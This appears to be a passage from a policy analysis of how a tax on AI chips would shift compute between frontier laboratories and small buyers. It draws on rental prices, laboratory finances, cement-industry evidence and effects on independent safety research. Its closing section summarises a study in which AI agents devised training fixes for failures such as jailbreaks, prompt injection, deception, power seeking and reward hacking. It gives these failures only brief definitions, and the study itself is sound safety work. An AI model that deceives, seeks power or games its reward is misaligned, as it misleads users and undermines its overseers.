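Many startups can also switch to a cheaper model. According to the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026), models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 deliver 96 percent of the intelligence of the best models at 40 percent of the cost. A startup that moved 15 percent of its work to a model at that price would cancel out a 10 percent price rise. But a startup that can switch without hurting its product has good reason to have done so already. In *Global Macro Strategy Tokenomics*, the trading firm Citadel Securities suggests that a recent fall in an index of spending on language models may partly reflect many users moving to cheaper ones. The startups most exposed to a tax would be those that need the best model available.

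Some startups that rent chips to run their own models can instead pay a frontier laboratory for access to one of its models. The startup's own use of compute then falls to zero, and the laboratory's rises. The whole shift counts as an increase in concentration, even though the startup's customers may hardly notice it.

How a higher price affects an open-source group that relies on donations depends on how the donor responds. If the donor gives a fixed sum in cloud credits, the effect is the same as with a cash grant. If the donor gives chip time, the gift costs the donor the rent it could have charged someone else. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), which draws on a monthly survey of more than 100 companies in the market, puts the rent of an H100 on a one-year contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. Each donated hour therefore cost the donor 65 cents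 more in March, and donors had fewer idle chips to give. Public data on whether they gave less do not seem to exist. A chip tax would not affect such a donor if it left rents unchanged, but it eventually would if it slowed purchases of new chips.

### Projects that cannot shrink

An elasticity describes buyers who cut their purchases slightly when the price rises slightly, but some projects can't be cut back that way. A group studying how a model's behavior changes during training needs the whole training run, and a run that stops at 80 percent may not answer its question.

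Suppose a group has $200,000 for a run that takes 100,000 H100-hours. At $1.70 an hour, it can buy about 118,000 hours. If the price rises 10 percent, to $1.87, it can still buy 107,000, so the run goes ahead as planned and the group's demand for it doesn't change. At $2.35, it can buy only 85,000 hours and has to redesign the project or give it up.

The number of such projects a tax would stop depends on how far their budgets exceed their costs. Suppose 100 groups each plan one run, with budgets spread evenly from zero to 100 percent above its cost. A 10 percent price rise would stop 10 of the runs. If the budgets were instead spread evenly from zero to 20 percent above the cost, the same rise would stop 50. Grants are probably closer to the second case, because applicants estimate the cost of the run first and then ask for roughly that amount.

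The groups that abandon their runs can spend the money on smaller experiments instead. If they do, their total compute falls by 9 percent, the same as it would without a minimum scale. It falls further only if they spend the money on something else or return it. So a minimum scale doesn't necessarily make small buyers cut more compute, but it changes which research they can do, and they lose large projects first.

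Frontier laboratories also have indivisible projects, and theirs are much larger. But a laboratory that runs many jobs at once can protect a training run by cutting elsewhere. CNAS lists the options for a company that is short of compute: stricter usage limits for customers, higher prices, less research, smaller models or a lower-quality product. Each would hurt the company, but a group with only one project doesn't have these options.

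### Frontier laboratories

The best evidence on a frontier laboratory's finances is the prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026, before its initial public offering. OpenAI has put off its own listing until next year, so it has no equivalent document. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, and spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge, mainly because its valuation had risen. The operating loss was $693 million, though the company made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter.

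Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the half-year, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). At the end of June it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. If a tax had raised the price of its compute by 10 percent and it had used the same amount, it would have paid about $900 million more over the six months. That would have more than doubled its operating loss, but it was less than 1 percent of its cash and short-term investments.

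Long contracts also limit how far Anthropic could cut its spending on compute. Even if it never uses the capacity, it owes Google at least $114.5 billion by 2033, Amazon $110 billion by 2036 and Microsoft $44.9 billion. The tax would have more influence on contracts that are conditional or not yet signed. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) cites a New York Times estimate that Anthropic's agreements for compute, chips and data centers total up to $807 billion over the coming decade, some of it conditional.

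Rivalry also makes large AI developers less likely to cut back on computing power when its price rises. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is for its AI to improve itself, and the company claims it will otherwise lose to its rivals. A company with that belief probably won't cut its training compute much because of a 10 percent price rise, especially when its rivals also pay the tax.

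The argument for the opposite view starts from how much of a laboratory's spending goes on compute. At Anthropic it was about 53 percent of operating costs in the first half of 2026. For a competitive industry in which costs grow in proportion to output, economists have a standard formula:

elasticity of demand for compute = s × η + (1 − s) × σ

Here s is compute's share of costs, η is the elasticity of customers' demand for the product, and σ measures how easily a company can replace compute with something else, such as engineers who make its software more efficient. When compute is a larger share of costs, a rise in its price raises the product's price more, so customers buy less.

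Suppose η is 1.5 and σ is 0.3. A laboratory with Anthropic's cost share then has an elasticity of 0.94, and a software startup that spends 10 percent of its costs on compute has an elasticity of 0.42, so the laboratory cuts its compute purchases by about twice the percentage that the startup does. If η is 2, the laboratory's elasticity rises to 1.2, and it cuts by more than a university group with a fixed grant. The values are invented, but the laboratory cuts more than this startup whenever η is larger than σ. A startup that spends half its costs on compute would respond much like the laboratory.

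Some of the AI laboratories' largest customers are sensitive to price. Kumar (2026), in *The AI economy could crash on mounting chip costs*, reports that Microsoft canceled most of its direct licenses for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, after its employees' AI use grew very large, and that Uber spent its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. A department with a fixed annual AI budget is in much the same position as a research group with a grant. But The Indian Express reports that customers who had spent $100 with Anthropic a year earlier were now spending about $900. Customers who raise their spending that fast probably value the product well above its price, and a price rise of a few percent wouldn't deter many of them.

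A laboratory could run into a hard limit on how much it can borrow. In one deal that Hindustan Times describes, a company set up for the purpose raised $35 billion of debt to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic, and the chip designer Broadcom backed most of the debt. If all the money went on chips and sellers passed on a 25 percent tax in full, the same debt would buy 20 percent fewer chips. Lenders would have to provide another $8.75 billion to keep the number of chips the same. If they refused, demand for chips under the deal would have an elasticity of one, as it does under a grant.

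Lenders and investors were already becoming more cautious in autumn 2026. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) describes a worldwide sell-off in AI shares and rising borrowing costs, and reports that some investors had cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week. Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed from about 140 percent in the second quarter to about 45 percent in the third. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a lab that buys enough compute for tenfold yearly growth but grows only fivefold would go bankrupt.

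While Anthropic has this much cash, its elasticity over a year or two is probably well below one. In a downturn it could quickly rise above one, because a laboratory that can't raise money has to cut new orders by far more than the tax alone would require. A less well-funded laboratory would reach that point sooner. Large buyers may therefore respond quite differently from one another, and data from one of them in an exceptionally good half-year is weak evidence of how the rest would respond.

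The hyperscalers can draw on profits from their other businesses, but their cash is limited too. In October, Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares. Hyperscalers can also put off replacing equipment. When server memory became scarce, Meta said it would run some of its older data centers longer than planned because it couldn't buy new servers fast enough. A tax would give every owner of old chips a similar reason to wait, and hyperscalers own more of these chips than anyone else.

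### Published estimates

The published estimates are for access to AI models, not for chips. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, use data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to models hosted by many providers. Several providers often host the same open-source model at different prices, so the economists can compare how much traffic each provider gets for the same model as its price changes. From 32,539 observations, each covering one provider and one model on one day, they estimate a price elasticity of 1.11. The standard error implies a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5, so the true elasticity could be above or below one.

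The estimate is preliminary, and it probably overstates how much users would cut back under a chip tax. When a user leaves one provider for a cheaper host of the same model, the first provider loses a sale but total use doesn't change. OpenRouter's software makes some of these switches automatically, because it chooses providers partly by price. A tax that raised every provider's costs would leave users with fewer cheap alternatives, so they would cut back less.

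*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2026) also uses OpenRouter data but compares different models with each other. A model that costs 10 percent less has only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use, which would mean an elasticity of about 0.06. This correlation almost certainly understates how much users respond to price, because expensive models tend to be better and their quality attracts users whom the price would otherwise drive away.

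The same paper comes closest to comparing buyers by size. Aubakirova and colleagues describe hobbyists as very cost-sensitive and businesses with important tasks as willing to pay high prices. They infer this from which models are popular and give no separate elasticity for either group. Hobbyists who switch to a cheaper model may also use it more, so their cost-sensitivity doesn't necessarily mean they use less compute. Several of the researchers are at OpenRouter or the venture capital firm a16z.

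There appear to be no published estimates of the price elasticity of demand for AI chips or rented chip time, and none for model access that separate large buyers from small ones. The premise that small buyers are more sensitive to price is therefore untested.

### The rental market in 2026

The closest thing to a test is the jump in chip rental prices between October 2025 and March 2026. Prices rose almost 40 percent, about four times as much as a 25 percent chip tax would raise the cost of compute if the full tax were passed on to buyers. A group with a fixed budget for renting H100s on one-year contracts could afford 28 percent fewer hours in March than in October.

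How badly a renter fared depended largely on its contract. According to SemiAnalysis, frontier laboratories dominate the market for four- and five-year contracts, which often cover tens of thousands of chips. Smaller laboratories and AI startups mostly sign for one to three years, and rentals of less than three months often come from whatever capacity is left. When demand surged, the frontier laboratories renewed their contracts for older H100s and rented more chips on shorter terms, so few came back onto the market. By early 2026 no chips of any type were available on demand. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, a modest order, half the providers it asked had sold out completely. Some of the largest specialist clouds no longer rented out single servers.

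In an earlier post, Tunguz (2026) writes that CoreWeave raised its prices by 20 percent and also lengthened its minimum contract from one year to three, so the smallest sum a customer could commit to rose 3.6-fold. At the March rate for a one-year contract, a server with eight H100s costs about $165,000 for one year and $494,000 for three. A group whose grant ends in 18 months can't sensibly sign for three years, even if it could afford the hourly rate.

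Renters who needed only one chip had more choice. The rental marketplace Spheron (2026), which sells such rentals itself, lists October prices for a single H100 from $1.99 an hour at Runpod's cheapest tier to $4.50 at Nebius. The services differ, but the choice of provider could still matter far more to a student than a chip tax would. Prices at the low end were also rising, though, and one provider, Hyperbolic, roughly doubled its rate from $1.50 an hour.

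Large buyers ran short as well. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was passing up projects for lack of compute, and Anthropic tightened its customers' usage limits at peak hours. Both companies wanted more chips than they could get, despite the price.

Large AI developers that keep buying chips as prices rise aren't necessarily insensitive to price, because their own growth caused much of the increase. CNAS puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $30 billion in April 2026, up from $9 billion four months earlier. A company whose revenue more than triples will buy more chips at a 40 percent higher price almost regardless of how sensitive it is to price. A tax would raise the price without bringing developers new customers.

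Contracts and shortages also complicate the comparison between the 2026 rent increases and a tax. Long fixed-rate contracts protected laboratories from rising rents in 2026, but they might not protect them from a new tax. Many small renters lost access because providers had run out of chips or insisted on longer terms. A tax would not directly cause either problem, and it might make chips slightly easier to find by reducing demand.

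The rise in memory prices is a closer parallel, because it increased the cost of every new server. Some prices for DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, rose by more than 600 percent in 2025, according to CNAS. Server makers then raised the price of AI servers by much more than the extra cost of the parts. SemiAnalysis reports that some cloud operators delayed or abandoned new deployments as a result; the hyperscalers kept expanding. This is the best sign from 2026 that smaller companies cut back first when hardware becomes more expensive. However, SemiAnalysis doesn't say how many operators pulled out or how large they were, and AI demand had helped push up memory prices. If most of those operators were specialist clouds, startups and academics lost chips they might have rented before they could decide whether to pay the higher price.

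## From purchases to shares of compute

Suppose large buyers use a share s of all compute before the tax, and small buyers use the rest, 1 − s. The price then rises by a fraction r. Large buyers have an elasticity of eL and small buyers an elasticity of eS. If both elasticities are constant, large buyers' use falls to s ÷ (1 + r)^eL and small buyers' use to (1 − s) ÷ (1 + r)^eS. Dividing the first amount by the sum of the two gives the large buyers' new share:

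new share = s ÷ [s + (1 − s) × (1 + r)^(eL − eS)]

If the elasticities are equal, the exponent is zero, the last factor is 1 and the share stays at s. If small buyers are more sensitive to price, the exponent is negative, the last factor is below 1 and the large buyers' share rises. When everyone faces the same price increase, the large buyers' share can rise only if small buyers are more sensitive to price. A larger price increase makes the change in share bigger but never reverses it.

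The table applies the formula to an invented case in which large buyers start with 90 percent of compute. In the first three rows, the price rises by 25 percent for everyone. The 90 percent is an assumption that no data support. The elasticities are also assumptions, since nobody appears to have estimated them for chips.

| Illustrative case | Large buyers cut | Small buyers cut | Large buyers' share afterwards |
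|---|---|---|---|
| Small buyers more sensitive (eL = 0.5, eS = 1) | 10.6% | 20% | 91.0% |
| Equally sensitive (both 1) | 20% | 20% | 90.0% |
| Large buyers more sensitive (eL = 1, eS = 0.5) | 20% | 10.6% | 89.0% |
| Equally sensitive (both 1), but prices rise 10% for large buyers and 25% for small | 9.1% | 20% | 91.1% |

The formula for the last row is slightly longer because each group has its own price increase. Large buyers' 90 units of compute fall to 90 ÷ 1.1, or 81.8, and small buyers' 10 units fall to 10 ÷ 1.25, or 8, so the large buyers' share is 81.8 ÷ 89.8. Unequal exposure to the tax can therefore raise concentration even if every buyer is equally sensitive to price. It has about the same effect here as the difference in elasticities in the first row.

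The group that cuts its purchases by the larger percentage loses share, and the two causes can also add up or cancel out. If large buyers have an elasticity of 0.5 and also face the smaller price increase, their share reaches 91.5 percent. If they have an elasticity of 1, against 0.5 for small buyers, but still face the smaller increase, their share barely changes, at 90.1 percent.

Chips are only part of the cost of compute, so a 25 percent tax on them would more realistically raise that cost by 10 percent. With the elasticities in the first row, large developers' share of compute would then be 90.4 percent.

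### A small change in share and a large loss

In the first row of the table, small buyers lose a fifth of their compute, but the large buyers' share rises by only one percentage point. The rise is small because small buyers start with only 10 percent of the compute and large buyers also cut their own use. For the large buyers' share to reach 95 percent, small buyers would have to cut their compute by 58 percent while large buyers cut theirs by 10.6 percent.

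The starting share affects the result only slightly. The five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. With that starting share and the elasticities in the first row, their share would rise to 73.2 percent.

Counting use instead of ownership gives a much lower starting share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute, owned or rented, five frontier developers used in December 2025. The median estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 percent of the roughly 16 million then operating. The tax would raise that share to 40.7 percent. Both calculations treat everyone else as a small buyer, so neither is a forecast for universities and startups. Anyone with an elasticity of 1 loses 20 percent regardless of the starting share.

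A change of one percentage point would be very hard to detect. It equals about 160,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for OpenAI alone is almost six times as wide, from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. The hyperscalers' share of ownership was already rising by more than one point per quarter. If the published shares looked the same a year after a government introduced a chip tax, that would be very weak evidence of whether small buyers had lost compute.

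The right measure depends on the concern. The large buyers' share is relevant to whether a few companies could dominate AI. It is a poor guide to whether a university group can still run its experiments, which depends on how much compute the group loses because of the tax. In the second row of the table, concentration doesn't change, but small buyers lose 20 percent of their compute. In the third row, the large buyers' share falls, and small buyers still lose 10.6 percent.

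A third concern is whether outsiders can keep up with the frontier laboratories, for example by repeating a laboratory's experiment at a similar scale. The ratio between the two groups' compute measures this better than their shares do. In the first row, large buyers go from having 9 times as much compute as small buyers to about 10 times as much. For a researcher who needs a tenth of a laboratory's compute to check its results, that increase would be more noticeable than the one-point change in share suggests.

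In a shortage, small buyers could lose less compute for the same change in share. If Nvidia has a queue and divides its chips in proportion to orders, it can add the tax to its prices and still sell as many chips as before. When orders fall as in the first row of the table, small buyers get about 9 of every 100 chips, down from 10, a loss of 9.6 percent instead of 20 percent. Large buyers get the chips that small buyers give up, so they end up with more compute than before the tax, which doesn't happen in any row of the table.

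### New purchases and existing chips

The formula gives the full effect only after buyers have replaced the chips they owned before the tax. Until then, the effect depends on how fast each group is growing.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2025. Suppose large buyers as a group did the same, going from 90 units of compute to 360, while small buyers stayed at 10 units and replaced a fifth of them. Without a tax, large buyers would end the year with 97.3 percent of compute. With a 25 percent price increase and the elasticities in the first row, large buyers would buy 241 new units instead of 270, and small buyers would replace 2 old units with 1.6 new ones. Large buyers would have 7.9 percent less compute than without the tax and small buyers 4 percent less, so large buyers' share would be slightly lower, at 97.2 percent.

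In that first year, the tax reduces concentration very slightly even though small buyers are twice as sensitive to price. The reduction doesn't last, because after five years the small buyers have replaced all their chips and lost the full 20 percent.

In this example, growth raises the large buyers' share of compute from 90 to 97.3 percent in a year, while the tax changes the result by about a tenth of a percentage point. When compute is growing this fast, a "cut" usually means slower growth. OpenAI could triple its compute under a chip tax and still have less than it would have had without the tax.

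### Concentration among the large buyers

The formula treats large buyers as one group, so it doesn't measure shifts in compute shares among them. Those shifts could matter for competition even if universities and startups were unaffected.

Companies with in-house chips are the clearest example. According to Epoch AI, Google relies mostly on its own TPUs, while the other hyperscalers still get most of their compute from Nvidia. If the tax authority undervalued TPUs, Google's costs would rise by less than its rivals'.

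The next table starts from Epoch AI's estimates for the five frontier developers. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which SpaceX acquired. The last column shows an invented case in which compute costs rise 5 percent for Google DeepMind and 10 percent for the others, and all five have an elasticity of 1.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Share of the five's total | Share after the tax (illustrative) |
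|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 28.1% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 26.7% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 19.2% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16.3% | 16.1% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10.0% | 9.9% |

Google DeepMind gains almost a point, and its gap with OpenAI narrows by about half. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for the five, treated as the whole market, rises only from about 2,219 to 2,229. Together the five use 8 percent less compute. If everyone else also cut by 8 percent, the five's combined share of world compute would stay the same, and the first table's measure would not change.

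A specific tax could have the opposite effect, because it raises the cost of cheap in-house chips by a larger percentage. If Google DeepMind's costs rose by 15 percent and the other four developers' costs rose by 10 percent, its share of the five developers' total compute would fall to 25.0 percent.

Anthropic would also benefit if Google passed on its lower tax to customers. Anthropic rents most of its compute from Google and Amazon, and Epoch AI reports that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. But Google competes with Anthropic and has little reason to share the savings while it can rent out every TPU it has. A sale of TPUs to Anthropic would also give the tax authority a market price to apply to the chips Google keeps, which would make them harder to undervalue.

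### A tax per chip and a fixed cost of entry

A chip tax grows with the number of chips a company buys, while a fixed cost, such as a license or safety certificate, is the same for a company with eight chips as for one with a million. If every AI developer had to pay $2 million a year for a license, the fee would equal a 20 percent tax for a startup that spends $10 million a year on compute. For Anthropic, at its rate of spending in the first half of 2026, it would equal a tax of about 0.01 percent.

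A per-chip tax mainly reduces how many chips each company buys, while a fixed cost, such as a license fee, reduces the number of companies. The fee doesn't make the next chip more expensive, so a company that has paid it buys as many chips as before. But some companies can't earn enough to cover the fee and never start.

The US cement industry offers evidence of how a fixed cost can protect established companies. *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (Ryan, 2012) studied the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which required additional environmental certification and testing for new cement plants. The amendments also created new emissions limits, but regulators took 12 years to finalize them. During the period studied, the rules therefore raised the cost of opening a plant without directly changing the cost of producing a ton of cement.

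Ryan couldn't observe what it cost to open a plant, so he inferred it from what companies did. He used data from 1980 to 1999 to describe when companies opened plants, closed them or changed their capacity. He looked for the costs that would make those decisions profitable, given what each company expected its rivals to do. If companies stay out of a market that looks profitable, the cost of entering it must be high. Finally, he simulated a typical regional market using his estimates of entry costs before and after 1990.

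The average cost of entering the cement industry rose by 22 percent, from about $183 million to $223 million. Companies opened 15 plants in the period before 1990 and only 4 afterwards. In Ryan's simulation of a market that already had two companies, the market had four companies 40 percent less often when entry costs were higher. The largest company's profits rose by 6 percent, and cement buyers were worse off. A conventional estimate would have counted the cost of complying with the rules and concluded that the rules hurt the established companies.

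Ryan estimates the total loss to cement companies and their customers at between $810 million and $3.2 billion, without counting the benefits of cleaner air. He says the upper figure has little merit for the whole country because it assumes the entire industry starts again from nothing. The lower figure has a standard error of $486 million, so the true loss could be close to zero.

The rise in entry costs is also several times the $5 million to $10 million that industry sources gave for the certification itself. Delays and legal risk might explain the difference. But Ryan compares the years before and after 1990, so his estimate may also include the effects of other changes that discouraged new plants but aren't in his model.

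Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't transfer directly to a chip tax. A cement company had to spend well over $100 million before it could sell its first ton, and the rules added to that sum. A startup can rent one chip for an hour and pay the tax on that hour, if the cloud company passes it on. Cement is also expensive to ship, so a typical regional market has only about four companies, and losing one matters a great deal. Ryan assumes that demand stays constant, which describes AI compute poorly. He also studies companies that sell cement, whereas the objection to a chip tax is about who gets to use chips.

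The comparison with cement works better for a startup that has to train a large model before it can sell anything. If the training run costs $100 million and compute becomes 10 percent more expensive, the startup needs another $10 million before it has any customers, so the chip tax is partly a cost of entry. An established laboratory has an advantage because it trained its current models before the tax. But it soon has to train new ones and pay the tax too, whereas cement companies that already had plants never had to pay the new entry cost.

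A tax per unit can also drive companies out of a market. Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2013), in *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics*, extended the cement model to simulate a charge on each ton of carbon dioxide. In their simulations, the higher cost of production leads some companies to close and others to reduce their capacity, so fewer companies own the remaining capacity. At a carbon price of $21 per ton, the loss to society exceeds $1 billion, but it is negligible if the model holds the number of companies and their capacity constant.

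The share formula has the same weakness as the simpler cement model, because it assumes that every buyer shrinks smoothly and none shuts down. The closest parallel to a cement company is a specialist cloud provider that competes on price, and its closure could cost its customers more than the tax. Fowlie and colleagues simulated a charge that nobody had imposed, in an industry that also faced untaxed imports, so their result shows that a flat charge per unit can increase concentration, but not that a chip tax would.

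Faivre and Cen compare taxes with other rules governments might impose on AI, and argue that regulation often burdens small firms more than large ones, because a large company can afford a compliance team while a small one has to hire consultants or learn the rules from scratch. A tax adds to what firms owe, but they already know how to file and pay taxes. The argument is even stronger for a chip tax collected from manufacturers and importers, because a university or startup that buys chips wouldn't have to file anything.

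This argument is about paperwork, and less paperwork doesn't make the chips cheaper. A startup that buys $1 million of chips might prefer a 25 percent tax to a certification rule that costs $500,000, but it would prefer a $50,000 rule to the tax. Faivre and Cen also warn that large AI firms could pass a tax on to smaller companies that use their systems, and that a large firm could avoid a tax on purchases of data-center compute by building its own data centers. A chip tax would be harder to avoid that way because the new data centers would still need chips.

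## What independent safety research would lose

Independent safety researchers study the risks of AI systems from outside the companies that build them, mostly at universities, nonprofits and government institutes. Safety teams inside frontier laboratories do similar work, but their employers supply their chips, so a tax would affect them differently. There seems to be no public estimate of how much compute independent researchers use. What they would lose depends on the kind of work they do and who pays for the chips.

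### What the research uses

Some researchers test finished models by sending prompts through a company's paid interface and looking for dangerous or deceptive answers. The company supplies the chips, so a tax affects these researchers only if the company raises its prices. Compute makes up about half of Anthropic's operating costs. If compute cost Anthropic 15 percent more and the company passed on the whole increase, its prices would rise by about 8 percent.

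A paid interface doesn't show what happens inside a model. Researchers who study that use open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, and they need enough chips to hold the whole model in memory. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 72 billion parameters takes up 144 gigabytes, so it needs at least two 80-gigabyte chips such as the H100. The tax raises what researchers pay for those chips, whether they buy or rent them. It affects research on smaller models much less. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that organizations without AI chips can run small versions on conventional servers, which a tax on AI chips wouldn't cover.

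Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further, for example to see whether a new method makes it less deceptive. A small experiment can take half an hour on one chip, while a large one can take thousands of chip-hours.

Projects that train a model from scratch are the most exposed to a chip tax, because they need many chips for weeks. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) estimates full training times from short timed runs on different machines. By its estimate, Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, would take 32 days to train on eight H100s. At the March 2026 rate of $2.35 an hour for a one-year contract, that costs about $14,400, and a 15 percent price rise adds $2,200. Independent researchers can't afford to train the largest models with or without a tax, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a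 state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Hardware, grants and free access

In April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues also surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions about the chips they could use. The typical respondent could use four at once, for days. Eighty-five percent had no budget for renting from a cloud company, and 66 percent rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines at 3 out of 5 or lower. The sample is small, and unhappy researchers may be overrepresented because they recruited respondents by word of mouth, on Twitter and through academic Slack channels. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still relies on the survey's figures two and a half years later.

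If most academics use machines that their university owns, a chip tax affects them only when the university replaces those machines. Universities have good reason to buy rather than rent. In 2024, a machine with eight A100s, the generation before the H100, cost less than $200,000, while reserving one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. A 15 percent price rise would add at most $30,000 to the purchase, which is much less than the university saves by owning, but it would have to pay the increase all at once. Some groups use desktop graphics cards such as the RTX 3090, which cost $1,300 at the time and would not be covered by a tax limited to data-center chips.

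Researchers whose own machines are too small can apply to the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024 and was due to expire two years later, according to GovExec (2026). In September 2026 the US National Science Foundation created a center to turn it into a permanent program. By then the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects, using resources from federal providers and more than 25 private partners. The new center has a budget of $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year, according to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which leads it (Bruch, 2026). The new center's main tasks are to coordinate the providers, run the portal and train users.

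Some NAIRR projects are close to safety research. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes one, the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University, which is meant to let US researchers examine the internal computations of large language models on a shared public cluster. Many groups can share one machine, so a higher chip price adds less to each group's costs than if each bought its own.

Access to public machines is uneven, though. Allen and Taufer report that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at universities with the highest level of research activity made up 71 percent of users of national computing resources and took about three-quarters of the computing time. A group at a smaller college may therefore have no good machine of its own and little experience getting time on a public one.

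AI companies also give researchers free or discounted access to their models. *After the Award* (2026) lists programs at OpenAI and Anthropic, and a Stanford scheme that distributes Google cloud credits. A $1,000 credit would cover about 7 percent fewer queries if prices rose by 8 percent. But a company can change its program at any time, which is a bigger risk to the researcher than the tax.

Many projects combine several of these sources. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026), a study of how funding shapes scientists' use of AI, discloses research credits from OpenAI and money from Microsoft and the foundation Open Philanthropy.

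### A project budget before and after the tax

The table shows a hypothetical one-year project in which two researchers fine-tune open-weight models and compare them with a company's closed model. The project uses 20,000 H100-hours, equal to a little more than two chips running all year, which is within the range Khandelwal and colleagues found. The hourly rate is again $2.35. In the last two columns, compute costs 15 percent more and the company passes on its higher costs in full. The 15 percent figure is slightly high for renters, since a 25 percent chip tax, if fully passed on, might add 29 cents an hour, or 12 percent of this rate.

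| Item | Before the tax | Same experiments | Same total budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Rented H100s | $47,000 (20,000 hours) | $54,050 (20,000 hours) | $46,200 (17,100 hours) |
| Access to a closed model | $10,000 | $10,800 | $10,800 |
| Total | $257,000 | $264,850 | $257,000 |

To run the same experiments, the group needs another $7,850, or 3 percent of its budget. Without that money, it could either give up 14.5 percent of its chip time or employ each researcher for two weeks less.

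The increase is small because salaries make up 78 percent of the original budget. A group that spent half its money on rented chips would need 7.5 percent more. A group with the same staff that only tested closed models, and spent $10,000 on access to them, would need 0.4 percent more.

Falling hardware prices would normally make up the loss fairly quickly. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an estimate from Stanford's 2025 AI Index that hardware costs fall about 30 percent a year. At that rate, a 15 percent price rise sets a group back by a little under five months. But rents rose in the winter of 2025–26, and cheaper hardware also helps frontier laboratories, so it may let a researcher repeat last year's experiment but not keep up with current models.

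### Whether chips are the main limit

If a group has more chips than its staff can use, losing a few won't reduce its research much. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita et al., 2024), which reports a 2022 survey of more than 500 US AI researchers, found that many were in roughly that position. Asked what they would spend money on first if a project's budget doubled, 52 percent said they would hire researchers, programmers or engineers, and about a fifth said they would buy compute. Respondents also abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute.

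Still, 76 percent of respondents had revised projects at least sometimes over the previous two years because they had too little compute, and those who already used the most were the most worried about getting more. A safety researcher who works with large open-weight models probably resembles these heavy users. But the survey predates ChatGPT and covers AI research in general, so it is a weak guide to what safety researchers need in 2026.

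Evidence on how much extra chips help research is mixed. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) finds that papers with more computing tend to receive more citations. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a study of papers at leading language-processing conferences, argues that extra computing does not guarantee more influential research. Neither paper measures whether research makes AI safer. The correlation with citations could also exist because well-known groups get both chips and readers more easily.

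For many university groups, getting a grant at all is the larger problem. Allen and Taufer report that NSF's total funding held steady in fiscal year 2025, but it awarded about 20 percent fewer new grants and the share of applications it funded fell from 26 to 19 percent. If a tax made every project 3 percent more expensive, as in the table, an agency with a fixed budget would fund 3 fewer projects in every 100, a real loss but several times smaller than the 2025 drop in new NSF grants.

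More money for chips also wouldn't give outsiders access to the models they may most want to study. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public. Outsiders need the company's permission to study those systems, with or without a chip tax.

### Automated researchers

The tax adds little to the cost of the project in the table because so much of its budget goes to salaries. That could change if AI agents take over some of the researchers' work, because agents run on chips. The best recent evidence on whether they can is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study at Anthropic by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026).

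The researchers gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the task of finding training methods that make small open-weight models behave better. They chose ten failures:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- jailbreaks, where a disguised request gets a harmful answer
- prompt injection, where the model follows instructions hidden in the material it is reading
- power seeking
- deception
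- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier work, proposed a method, wrote the code and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200. A separate program then scored the result on three to five public tests and checked that the model hadn't become much worse at general tasks. The agents could build on one another's results, but they were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions.

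For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on another test the agents never saw. For comparison, 28 researchers, each with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, spent up to eight hours on each of 30 ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures in the comparison, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20 percent.

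The comparison gives the agents an advantage. The human researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest, and they limit their claims to failures that existing tests can measure. But much of safety research consists of finding failures that nobody has a test for yet.

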